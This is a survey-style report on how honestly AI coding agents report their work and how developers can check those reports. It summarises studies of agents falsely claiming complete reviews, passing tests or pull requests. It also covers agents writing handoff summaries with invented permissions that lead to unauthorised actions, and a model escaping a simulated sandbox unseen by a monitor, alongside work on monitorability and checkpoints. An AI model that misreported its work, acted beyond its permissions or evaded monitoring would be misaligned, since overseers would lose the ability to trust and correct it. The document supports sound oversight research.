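Nearly a third of the claims in these reports were about outcomes, such as "All tests pass." In one session where the agent made that claim, it had searched the text of the test files but never run a test. In a different session, the agent claimed to have created a pull request, but according to the log it had only inspected an automated build and its configuration files.

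Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to measure how common such claims were, but their method failed validation. It used a language model to judge the harder cases, and found 35.3% of claims unsupported by the log. When the researchers checked 99 of the model's judgements by hand, they found support for 36% of those claims, while the model had found it for 67%. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.185, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They therefore drew no conclusion from the 35.3%. The true share of unsupported claims may well be higher, since the model erred mostly in the agent's favour, but the 99 claims were not a simple random sample and can't be used to produce a better estimate.

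An overclaim is a statement in an agent's report that it did work when the trace shows it did not. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to measure overclaiming that relies less on a model's judgement. Its test, OverclaimBench, gives an agent a collection of files to review, and a program checks which ones the agent looked at. A second model then compares that record with the agent's report.

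One of the five tasks is a security audit of a billing service with 100 files, much like the developer's audit of route handlers. The others involve a server configuration, a software release, 240 mathematical proofs and a software team's backlog. Every collection was small enough for the models to read at once, and the researchers asked agents to explain the scope of their review. They ran 12 models 20 times on each task, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three tasks, leaving 1,140 runs.

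An agent counted as having looked at a file if it or one of its subagents saw a single line that appeared in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. The report was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs. Agents falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8% of the incomplete runs and did not mention the gap in another 27.5%.

Every model produced misleading reports in most of its incomplete runs, from 59.0% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 96.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna. All of Opus 5's misleading reports falsely claimed complete coverage. Grok-4.6 made that claim in only 10% of its incomplete runs, but in 66% it did not mention the gap.

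Failing to mention a gap is easier to defend than falsely claiming complete coverage. An agent can sensibly search a large collection without opening every file, and a user who wants a one-page brief on the main risks might not mind. But these agents were directly asked to explain what they had covered.

Each task also had one to four planted defects, such as code that checked authorisation for only the first account in a batch. The researchers counted how often agents missed them.

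| Coverage and report | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Some files untouched, complete review claimed | 58.2% |
| Some files untouched, gap unmentioned | 42.0% |
| Some files untouched, gap admitted | 76.8% |
| Every file touched | 32.4% |

When agents falsely claimed that a review was complete, they missed defects about 1.8 times as often as when they touched every file, probably because they had not read the relevant code. They reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had seen all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects, but a developer who reads the admission knows there is more to check.

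An agent's true claim to have looked at every file also offers limited reassurance, because reviews in which the agent did so still missed nearly a third of the defects. In 18% of these reviews, the agent had read less than half of the lines. Sometimes it had read the right lines and still missed the error. When the researchers gave a model a single proof with a faulty step, the reports that approved the proof included a claim of a line-by-line check but restated the step in corrected form. A developer reading one of these reports would find a valid argument and no hint that the file contained a different one.

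These rates probably overstate how often agents mislead people in everyday work. Smyth and colleagues used large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, so comparisons between companies deserve caution.

The researchers suspect that training rewards reports that look successful, though they did not test this. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier o3 model, and responded by changing training to reward honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still produced misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 model is less likely than earlier ones to falsely claim that it has completed a task, so some training changes may help.

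### False claims in ordinary work

The best estimate for ordinary coding sessions comes from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They took 435 reports from a random sample of SWE-chat sessions and checked each by hand against the conversation and tool records that preceded it. In 37.2% of the reports, at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond what they established, and most of these reports had more than one such claim. They did not count a claim as false merely because the agent had not tested it. The 37.2% is not directly comparable with the 35.3% that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich discarded, which was a share of claims rather than reports.

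To find out what such claims are about, Yang and colleagues used a different set of cases, in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem. They sorted 339 claims into four categories. Some claims belong to more than one category, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent wrote "Done" after 225 tests passed, but it had pushed the change to the wrong repository. |
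| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were 10. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent presented one possible cause of silent audio as the established cause. |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a fix as live and healthy, but the health check applied to an older version. |

In several of these examples, the agent had done real work. The 225 tests did pass, and the service was healthy. A developer who checked either fact would find it true and might then trust the rest of the report, but neither showed that the change had reached its destination.

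Admitted cases are a biased sample. A user had to notice the problem and the agent had to concede it, so easily noticed errors are overrepresented. Users will discover a missing feature as soon as they try it, but they may never question a plausible account of why a bug occurred. Faulty explanations could therefore be more common than 12.4%. The researchers also set aside 56 admitted claims that they could not settle from the surviving records. The 37.2% figure doesn't depend on admissions, but it comes from developers who chose to publish recordings of their sessions and may not be typical.

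Counting only false claims of completion gives a lower rate. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build new agents or improve existing ones, then compared the final reports with the records. The records contradicted claims of completion in 6 of 42 reports on new agents and 3 of 19 on improved ones, or 15% overall. They contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure. Sixty-one reports are too few to be conclusive, but an overseer can reasonably trust an admission of failure more than a claim of success.

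In another part of the test, coding agents added features to existing agents, and some of the modified agents had the same fault as the coding agents. Of the 33 runs that delivered a product, 13 produced an agent that reported outcomes its own logs or files contradicted.

### Reports that follow the plan

Agents often depart from their plans. In the 2,646 SWE-chat sessions where Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could compare a stated plan with the log, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of the planned steps. The size of the departure did not predict whether the developer later changed the agent's code, so a departure alone is not a sign of bad work. It becomes a problem for oversight if the agent's report describes what it planned instead of what it did.

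To test for this, the researchers turned the plan, the log and the report into sequences of action types. They then measured how much of the report's sequence also appears, in the same order, in each of the other two:

drift = (share of the report found in the plan) − (share of the report found in the log).

They call this measure "repair". Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files, edits one and stops, then reports that it read, edited and tested. All three steps in the report are in the plan, but only two are in the log, so the drift is 1 − 2/3, or 1/3. A positive score means the report is closer to the plan than to the work.

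The median drift score across 2,327 sessions was zero, and 38.7% of sessions had a positive score, so reports were not generally closer to the plan than to the log. But drift tended to be higher when the agent had departed further from its plan, with a rank correlation of 0.55. After the largest departures, the typical report resembled the abandoned plan more than the log.

Some of that correlation follows from how the score is calculated. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so the report can't match the plan better than it matches the log, and the score can't be positive. The positive scores after large departures from the plan are better evidence, because a departure makes a positive score possible but not inevitable. These scores still cover only broad types of action and their order, so they don't show that the agents lied about results.

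Drift is a particular risk for developers who judge finished work by the quality of its plan, as several developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues did. If the plan and the report both list a test that never ran, comparing them will make the developer more confident, whereas checking the log would reveal that the test was skipped.

### Claims that pass through an orchestrator

In an orchestrated workflow, the agent that writes the final report may have done little of the work it describes. Suppose a subagent opens one route handler, sees that the file imports an authentication module, and reports "authentication present" without checking whether the code ever uses it. The orchestrator receives that message along with 99 others and tells the developer that all 100 handlers are protected. The orchestrator's trace contains no sign of the error. The developer would have to open the right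 subagent's trace or test the route to find it.

Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". They ran a separate experiment with six Claude and GPT models to see how delegation affects reports. The instructions prohibited subagents in 600 runs and required them in another 600.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
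|---|---|---|
| Files touched, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Reviews with a file untouched, of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of those incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading share of all 600 reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Subagents improved the reviews. They also made misleading reports less common overall, because far fewer reviews were incomplete. But when a gap remained, the report was less likely to mention it. False claims of complete coverage fell from 34.5% to 16.3% of all runs, while reports that left a gap unmentioned rose from about 12% to 14%. This is possibly because the remaining gaps were smaller and the orchestrator had no information about them, but the experiment did not test this.

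Using subagents is still a fairly easy choice for a developer, because it roughly halved the number of false claims of completeness and found many more defects. But the developer shouldn't treat a report without a warning as evidence that the subagents covered everything.

*Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of AI search, describes an orchestrator that adopted a subagent's guess, 1913, as its final answer. Orchestrators also introduced errors by adding assumptions when they rewrote the user's request for a subagent, so the subagent could report accurately on a question the user hadn't asked. When GPT-5 added information about the medium to requests about books newer than its training data, only 4–6% of that information was correct.

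Passing work through a weaker model can also remove the signs that something is wrong. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) found that an orchestrator adopted a false record in 1 of 180 runs when it read the files itself and in 75 of 180 when it relied on a weaker subagent, whose summaries often left out the warning sign. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced runs where one agent formed a mistaken belief and another acted on it, and reports that this pattern is also common in failures without an attacker.

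### Summaries that agents write for their successors

A long-running agent also writes reports that its user may never see. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when an agent approaches that limit, it writes a summary of its work, drops most of the earlier history and continues from the summary. This is called compaction, and Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex do it automatically. The instance that continues the work treats the summary as its own notes, which often include what it is allowed to do next and what needs approval.

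Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, tested how often such notes invent rules. The agents did small, artificial jobs such as updating customer records or publishing a report, and a ledger listed exactly what they were allowed to do. Chu could therefore compare each summary with the true permissions. In the main test on new tasks, the two models had these rates:

| Model | Summaries with an invented restriction | Summaries with an invented permission |
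|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.4% | 1.3% |

The true rates may be higher, because AI readers checked only the summaries that a simple filter had flagged. If 100 agents in a large workflow each wrote one summary at gpt-oss-20b's measured rates, the developer could expect one or two invented permissions and two or three invented restrictions. But Chu's tasks each included a tempting but forbidden action, so ordinary work might produce fewer.

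Invented permissions are the more dangerous kind of error. In one task, Ben Mehta approved renaming a folder and then withdrew his approval, but the summary described the approval as still valid. Chu restarted the successor from that point four times, and it renamed the folder in two of those runs. When Chu replaced the false sentence with harmless filler, the successor never renamed the folder.

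Across 30 such cases, successors took unauthorised actions in 24 of 120 runs with the original summaries and in 7 of 120 after Chu replaced the false sentences. They took none when they had the full history. Chu decided to combine these cases only after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48 runs. The evidence that invented permissions lead to unauthorised actions is fairly good for gpt-oss-20b, but it comes from only a few types of task.

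An invented restriction mostly wastes time, for example when an agent asks the overseer to approve something the agent was already free to do. This is still harmful if it adds to a stream of prompts the overseer approves by reflex. Chu's evidence that the false sentences cause such requests is weak. In the test planned beforehand, successors sought confirmation in 85% of the runs that used the original summary and 80% of those without the false restriction, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A follow-up found a somewhat larger effect, which came mostly from Qwen3-8B.

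A small change to the agents' instructions worked better than editing the summaries. Chu replaced the sentence "Some actions need approval" with one explaining that an action needs approval only if the rules or the user's request require it. On new tasks, the share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, while agents asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before. This could backfire in an organisation with unwritten rules.

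Both models are much smaller than the ones behind commercial coding agents. A larger related model, gpt-oss-120b, invented restrictions in 1.3% of summaries and permissions in 0.2%. The successor agents in Chu's tests never saw the user's original request, so they may have relied more on the summary than a commercial agent would.

Larger models have this problem too. Chu describes OpenAI's reports on its own models during training, in which the company flagged some summaries for containing instructions to conceal failures and secretly fabricate missing data. It flagged 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's. These rates are from training, not from released products, and OpenAI says that better grading reduced them in later runs.

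A mistake in a handoff summary can also reach the final report. If an agent compacts its history halfway through an audit and wrongly notes that it has checked the first 50 route handlers, its successor may repeat that claim without knowing it is false. A developer who compared the report with only the second half of the trace would find no contradiction, because the evidence that the agent skipped some of those handlers would be in the first half.

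## Do independent summaries and linked evidence make review reliable?

A developer can have a separate model read an agent's trace and either summarise it or link each claim in the final report to the record that supports it, rather than rely on the agent's account of its own work. Both methods can save a lot of reading, but they make a review more reliable only if the evidence behind them is sound. A test result is usually much better evidence than another model's description.

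### Summaries of summaries

The traces from an audit of 100 route handlers are too long for one person to read, and may be too long for one model to take in at once. A program can cut them into pieces and have a model summarise each piece. It then joins neighbouring summaries, has the model summarise those, and repeats this until a single page remains for the developer. If the developer reads there that a subagent gave up on a file, they can open the summaries beneath it, level by level, down to the tool call itself.

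If each step shortens the text by a factor of five, the 59,000-word trace that would take four hours to read becomes 11,800 words after one step, 2,360 after two and about 470 after three, which takes two minutes to read.

The method goes back to an OpenAI project that aimed to let people supervise a model on work too long for them to check directly. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise novels. They split each book into about 200 passages on average, and usually needed three rounds of merging to reach a single summary.

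People rated each summary only against the text the model had just read, which might itself be a set of summaries. Collecting ratings from people who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much. But under this method, a summary could earn a high rating by faithfully repeating a mistake from the level below. Summaries of whole books scored lower than the individual steps, because they contained the errors from every level.

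GPT-3 is far behind current models, so its scores are a poor guide to the quality of summaries today, but some of its mistakes came from the method. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model saw only that passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. Wu and colleagues also point out that a detail in a mystery novel may seem unimportant until a later chapter explains it. Similarly, a subagent in a workflow might make a folder readable by everyone, which looks harmless until another subagent saves a password there 300 steps later.

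Anthropic has used the method to look for misuse of Claude's ability to operate a computer. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, explain that some harms are visible only across many interactions. A request to click a button might be part of a website test or of a scheme to defraud advertisers. Their system summarizes each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred tokens. It then combines many of these summaries, usually from a single user, into a report that cites representative interactions. If the report seems to describe a violation, a staff member opens the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

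When staff compared the interaction summaries with the originals, they judged 96% accurate enough to assess harm and 98% complete enough. These figures include summaries with minor errors or gaps, and they are averages, so the rate could be lower for the rare interactions that matter most. There is no similar figure for the combined reports, which Sumers and colleagues found harder to assess. In the process they describe, staff opened the originals only after a report raised suspicion, so they would usually have missed a harm that the summaries omitted.

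Summaries can also help a model that monitors other models. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) found that hierarchical summaries improved monitoring and Claude 4 Sonnet gained more from them than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But success rates on computer tasks were typically between 65% and 85%, which the researchers considered too low for a safeguard used alone.

There is less evidence that layered summaries help people catch errors. In *AgentLens* (2024), a study of a visual tool for following simulated agents, every participant approved of the layered structure, and some said it helped them find key events quickly, but people can like a display without catching more errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a citation view that linked a written justification to screenshots, and its users still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

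### How much three levels can lose

Suppose a decisive detail, such as a line showing that a subagent never opened the thirtieth route handler, has a 90% chance of surviving each level of summary. With three levels, its chance of reaching the developer is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729,

or about 73%. More than a quarter of such details would disappear before the developer read anything. To get 95% of them through three levels, each level would have to keep about 98.3%. The developer also has to recognise the problem. If they recognise half of the problems that reach them, they catch only about 36% overall.

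This calculation assumes that a detail's chance of surviving one level doesn't depend on what kind of detail it is or on what happened to it at the level below. This independence assumption probably fails for real summaries in several ways.

Some kinds of detail are easier to keep than others. A model might always keep failed tests and deletions but always drop skipped files. If skipped files make up a tenth of the decisive details, the model keeps 90% of those details in a test of any single level. It also keeps 90% after three levels, because the first level removes all the skipped files. That is better than the 73% that would remain if each level independently lost 10%, but the developer would never learn about a skipped file, and having the same model summarise the trace again wouldn't help.

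One loss can also make the next more likely. If the first summary turns "the login test failed" into "some tests need attention", the next is more likely to leave it out. If successive summaries keep 90%, 80% and 70% of the details, only about half reach the developer. Details that matter only in combination, such as the open folder and the password, may be unlikely to survive even the first summary if they fall in different pieces.

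Reading a random sample of the original trace does little to improve the developer's chance of seeing a particular detail. Reading 5% of the pieces raises that chance only from 73% to 74%. The sample is more useful for estimating how much the summaries leave out, as long as it includes pieces that the summaries gave no reason to suspect.

### Written evidence and test results

A reviewer might do better with organised notes that match each change to a requirement and warn of possible gaps. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, using models as the reviewers. They collected 411 real traces from three coding agents, along with 101 controlled cases, some of which had a known piece missing. The reviewers were smaller or older models than GPT-5.4, the main agent under review. They could accept a patch (a set of code changes), reject it or say they were uncertain.

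The main set contained 154 traces from GPT-5.4. Official tests, which neither the agent nor the reviewers could see, marked 101 of the resulting patches as defective, and in 76 of those the agent had left out something the task required. In one task, the agent had to make a feature of Django, a tool for building websites, reject any value other than true or false. It added a check and a test, and the change looked right. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to "True", so the feature still accepted 1.

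Reviewers who saw only the code changes missed most omissions. In a development set of 32 traces, the smallest reviewer, Llama-3.1-8B, accepted all nine patches that contained an omission. GPT-4.1 caught 27% of omissions. Giving reviewers the full trace did not solve the problem.

With organised notes, GPT-4.1 rejected 91% of the defective patches in the development set, but also 86% of the correct ones. The notes mostly made it more likely to reject any patch. Nobody had tested the warnings, and some were trivial. One correct patch drew a warning because it edited a test file, which is a normal part of fixing a bug.

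The researchers then gave reviewers the results of the official tests and compared the two kinds of evidence on another 122 traces.

| Reviewer | Defective patches rejected, with notes | Defective patches rejected, with test results | Good patches rejected, with notes | Good patches rejected, with test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 70% | 98% | 75% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5 (32B) | 69% | 96% | 66% | 9% |
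| Qwen-2.5 (72B) | 43% | 91% | 44% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 51% | 100% | 41% | 0% |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 28% | 90% | 19% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 100% | 62% | 0% |

Five of the six reviewers caught more defects and rejected fewer good patches when they had test results. The exception, the 72B version of Qwen-2.5, caught far more defects with test results but still rejected nearly half of the good patches. The numbers in brackets are model sizes in billions of parameters. Larger reviewers were not consistently better, and the largest model with a listed size caught the fewest defects from notes.

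The researchers present the near-perfect scores as an upper limit because the same official tests decided which patches counted as defective. In effect, they gave reviewers the answer and told them to treat it as decisive. The more informative finding is that the notes helped little. When Llama used them, it rejected good patches slightly more often than defective ones.

Some reviewers made mistakes even when the evidence contained the answer. In a separate set of 61 correct patches, Llama rejected 10 after misreading the evidence, claiming that tests had failed while citing a line that recorded a pass. Guo and colleagues recommend that a program act directly on a clear test result, without asking a small model to interpret it.

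Developers rarely have a complete set of official tests, so the researchers also tried to produce the evidence automatically. Their system rejected empty patches and patches that caused certain coding errors. For the rest, a model wrote a test from the task description and the patch. The system kept the test only if the old code failed it, which showed that the test could detect the missing behaviour. It then ran the test on the new code. Llama judged any patch that these steps didn't settle.

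On 121 traces, this system caught 76% of the defective patches but rejected 66% of the good ones. The automatic steps settled only 36 cases. The other 85 went to Llama, which made 19 of the 21 false rejections.

When a generated test failed on the new code, the patch was defective 82% of the time, but when the test passed, the patch was good only 30% of the time. About the same share of all patches that changed any code were good, so a pass was very weak evidence that a patch worked. In another Django task, a generated test covered only part of what the task required, and a defective patch passed it. One passing test doesn't prove that the work is finished, especially when a model wrote the test.

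All of these reviewers were models, so applying the results to people is an inference, though other experiments make it plausible. In the silent-defect experiment, participants rarely fixed a defect unless they had produced evidence that exposed it. The checklists that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared from traces resemble organised notes, and they did not help people catch more errors. The size of the effect could be quite different in people. An experienced developer would probably ignore a warning about an edited test file and so reject fewer good patches than GPT-4.1 did, while a tired one might ignore all the warnings and miss more defects.

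### Linking claims to the record

Another approach keeps the agent's report but attaches evidence to each claim. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that records a session with a coding agent and turns it into a map. The lowest level contains the original messages, tool calls and results. A model groups these into steps and phases at higher levels, then adds links showing, for example, that a command produced a file, a test checked a change, or a result supports a claim. A reviewer can start from a sentence in the final report and follow the links back to the original output.

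In one demonstration, an agent added a route-finding function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. Its final message reported one passing test run. The map showed that an earlier run had covered the main behaviour. Only later did the agent consider what should happen when a point on the route doesn't exist, and it then added a safeguard and a test for that case. The reviewer could see from the map which behaviour each test covered, while the final message didn't explain this.

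Links are good at exposing unsupported claims. In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, the agent claimed to have pushed its changes to a remote server, but the log contained no push command. A link can also reveal that the agent used the wrong source. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, count a report as misleading if the agent can't open a required file and uses a substitute without saying so. A reviewer who followed the link would see that it led to a different file.

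A claim about a result should link to a test of that result. A link to the edit is enough to support "I edited the login page", but it doesn't show that "the login page works". Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that interfaces mark any claim about a result when the log contains no such test. Even a genuine test may be too narrow. For example, a claim that a billing function works could link to a test that passed but didn't cover refunds.

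Links can't expose an action that the report doesn't mention, because the reviewer starts from the report's claims. An agent could make four accurate, well-supported claims and leave out that it deleted a folder. This is a serious gap when a typical report mentions only about one action in eleven. The reviewer also has to check the log for actions that the report leaves out.

A full list of those actions would be nearly as long as the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that on average 87% of the actions matched nothing in the agent's stated plan, so comparing the log with the plan doesn't narrow the list much. It would be more practical to have a program pick out deletions, forced overwrites and other hard-to-undo commands, and show them to the developer whether or not the report mentions them. Such commands were rare in the SWE-chat sessions, so this list would usually be short.

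The links can be wrong. LEDGER copies the original records automatically, but a model decides how to group and connect them, and Kim and colleagues warn that its choices may be incomplete or vary between attempts. They present two demonstrations but no user tests, so we don't know whether the tool helps people catch more errors.

The problem could be substantial, since the model that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used to match claims to actions often marked claims as supported when the researchers found no support by hand. Reviewers therefore have good reason to open the linked record before accepting an important claim, rather than treat the link itself as evidence.

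### What the trace leaves out

Summaries and links can only draw on the trace, which may omit some of the agent's work. Kim and colleagues note that their method for recording tool calls as they happen may miss some, so their tool also keeps a copy of the session transcript and flags entries it can't interpret.

The larger gap is in reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. These steps can help a reviewer understand why an agent ran a command, but saved traces often contain little of them. Only 670 of the 5,851 SWE-chat sessions had separate entries for the model's thinking. Those entries had a median length of 40 characters, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich think they were probably summaries of the original reasoning.

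Recent models can also do more without writing their reasoning down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI's article *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), reports that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

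One of AISI's tests measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing any working. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives difficulty as the time a strong competition student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model AISI had previously tested. Recent models were also better at keeping particular content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

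Written reasoning will probably continue to become a less reliable guide as models improve. In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models that are better at predicting text can also do more reasoning without writing it down. They also expect this decline, although they acknowledge that their measures are imperfect.

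For a developer, this is a bigger problem for understanding why an agent did something than for finding out what it did. An agent still has to call tools to read files, edit code and run tests. If it skips an authentication check without writing down a reason, testing the route can reveal that the check is missing.

Reviewing actions alone has limits too, particularly if an agent is trying to avoid detection. AISI asked models to escape a simulated sandbox while another model monitored their actions without seeing their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated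 actions.

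## At which steps do errors enter, and where can they still be stopped?

An overseer who can check only a few steps of a workflow has to choose them well, because a check can't catch an error that hasn't happened yet and may be useless once the damage is done. Even a well-timed check can miss an error that doesn't look wrong yet.

### Origin, symptom and point of no return

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent working in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of searching the staff directory for Alex. It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended with nothing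 copied and the account still under the wrong name.

The error originated in the decision to rename the account. Its symptoms, the first visible signs of failure, were the long wait and the missing repository. The point of no return is harder to place because it depends on the effect. An administrator could still change the name back, but nobody could unsend the message. Restarting the agent from an earlier saved state would not restore the account's name.

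A prompt asking permission to rename the account would have come almost where the error began, before any harm was done. Someone who reviewed only the final result would have noticed the missing repository immediately, but might never have learned that the account had been renamed.

### How early errors start

The same paper, from November 2026, analysed 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, most of them answering research questions. In the 88 runs from the larger of its two collections, the fault that led to the failure entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. The median delay between the fault and its symptom was 67% of the run. Part of that delay comes from how the symptom is defined, as the point where the agent gives its failing output as final or where the run ends.

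Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, instead looked for the first visible sign of trouble in 1,184 failed runs of coding agents, with a median length of 27 steps. In half of the runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7, could no longer recover by about step 12, and had shown visible trouble by about step 16. Two people checked the labels for every run and mostly agreed. The models date from 2025, so the timings may differ for current agents.

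At step 2 of one of these runs, an agent tried to enter the folder that held a code repository. The command failed without an error message, so the agent built a website in the wrong folder. The first sign of a problem came at step 23, when it tried to save the site to the repository.

The median run became unrecoverable only one step after the decisive error. Zhao and colleagues call an error unrecoverable if the agent never went on to correct it, even if correction was still possible, so this figure doesn't measure how long an overseer has to step in. A person who noticed the misplaced website at step 23 could probably have moved the files. An overseer's last chance to correct an error may come much later than the agent's, or much earlier if the agent has sent a message or deleted something.

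### Evidence that nobody used

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trace already contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 88% of those 68 runs, no agent acted on it. Sometimes an agent mentioned the evidence and carried on. One agent that was supposed to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

A person or another model could search the trace for contradictions. According to the analysis, an independent model reading the unused evidence could have found the fault in 70 runs, compared with 31 for human review. Nobody reran the agents with these checks in place, so the numbers are informed guesses.

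An overseer who rewinds a workflow to just before an error usually has to change the workflow's instructions too. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it. In another 35, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough.

An AI model, Claude, did all of the annotation, with a separate instance reading each trace. The researchers compared its results with existing human labels for the 88 runs, which marked the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. Claude placed the origin of the error at the labelled step in 40 runs and within one step of it in 52. It placed the origin earlier than the label in 37 runs, which is reasonable because it was looking for where the error began, and later in 11. Agreement within one step was lower in the long runs (45%) than in the short ones (66%),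 which had fewer steps to choose from. The comparison gives fair support to the finding that faults enter early, but it doesn't test the judgements about ignored evidence or restored state, which no person checked.

The sample also contains only failures. Agents may often notice contradictory evidence and correct themselves, but those runs would tend to succeed and be left out. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. So the 95 runs can't show how often agents make errors, how often they ignore evidence in general, or how many sound runs a search for contradictions would flag.

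### Checking the task and the plan

These findings favour early checks, but an early check can only find errors that already exist. The main places to put a checkpoint differ in what they can catch and what they come too late to prevent:

| Checkpoint | Errors it can catch | What it comes too late to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Task specification | A wrong or missing requirement | Nothing, because work has not begun |
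| Plan | A bad method or a stated false assumption | Very little, if the agent has only read files |
| Handoff between agents | A garbled instruction or an unsupported finding | Anything the first agent has already done |
| Irreversible or external action | A harmful action, if the prompt reveals the harm | Wasted work that led up to it |
| Final delivery | Any error that shows in the result | Effects that have already left the workspace |

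*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, recommends that agents confirm the goal and scope before starting, as well as asking about individual actions. Confirmation alone would have corrected few of the 95 failures, because the original request was defective in only 4. But according to the analysis, a written agreement on the goal, limits and required evidence could have addressed the fault in 64, because the work could later be checked against it.

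Zhao and colleagues have more direct evidence that requirements help later checks. They gave a model the first part of a run and had it judge whether the agent could still recover. The model caught 18.2% of unrecoverable cases when given only the task's name and 28.8% when also given the core requirements. For errors where the agent had ignored a requirement, the rate rose from 3% to 22%. The model raised few false alarms early in successful runs, but it still missed most failures and rarely caught one while the agent could still recover.

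When the developer writes "every route must reject a request from someone who is not logged in", that requirement is more useful for testing the code later than for preventing mistakes at the start.

Plans give the overseer more to examine. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, Claude proposes its approach and the user can edit, reject or approve it before work begins. A false assumption is easy to correct then, if the plan states it. However, only 37 of the 95 faults entered while the system was setting up the task or choosing a plan, action or delegation, and some of those choices came mid-run. At least 58 faults could not have appeared in an opening plan, and most of these entered as the agents carried out the work or interpreted the results. For example, the agent that built a website in the wrong folder may have had a sound plan.

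### Does rejecting a plan show scrutiny?

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission requests, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* similarly describes overall strategy as the level where users "most want to exercise judgment".

But users may want to exercise judgement without having found an error. They might reject a sound plan because they prefer another database, want a smaller change or have thought of a new feature. Such choices come up often. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stops on its own, the most common reason, at 35%, is to offer the user a choice between approaches.

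Suppose 10 out of 100 plans have a serious flaw. One user rejects all 10, plus 29 others as a matter of taste. Another rejects 39 plans for reasons that have nothing to do with the flaws. Both have a rejection rate of 39%, but the first user catches all 10 flawed plans and the second catches only about 4.

The high rejection rate is still encouraging. It is hard to have a preference about a plan without reading at least some of it, so most users are probably not approving plans unread. Users who state a preference are also sometimes correcting a real error. If Claude plans to add a login page when the developer wanted to protect an existing one, the developer may be the only person who can tell. The 39% figure doesn't show whether users would notice a missing step in a plan they liked.

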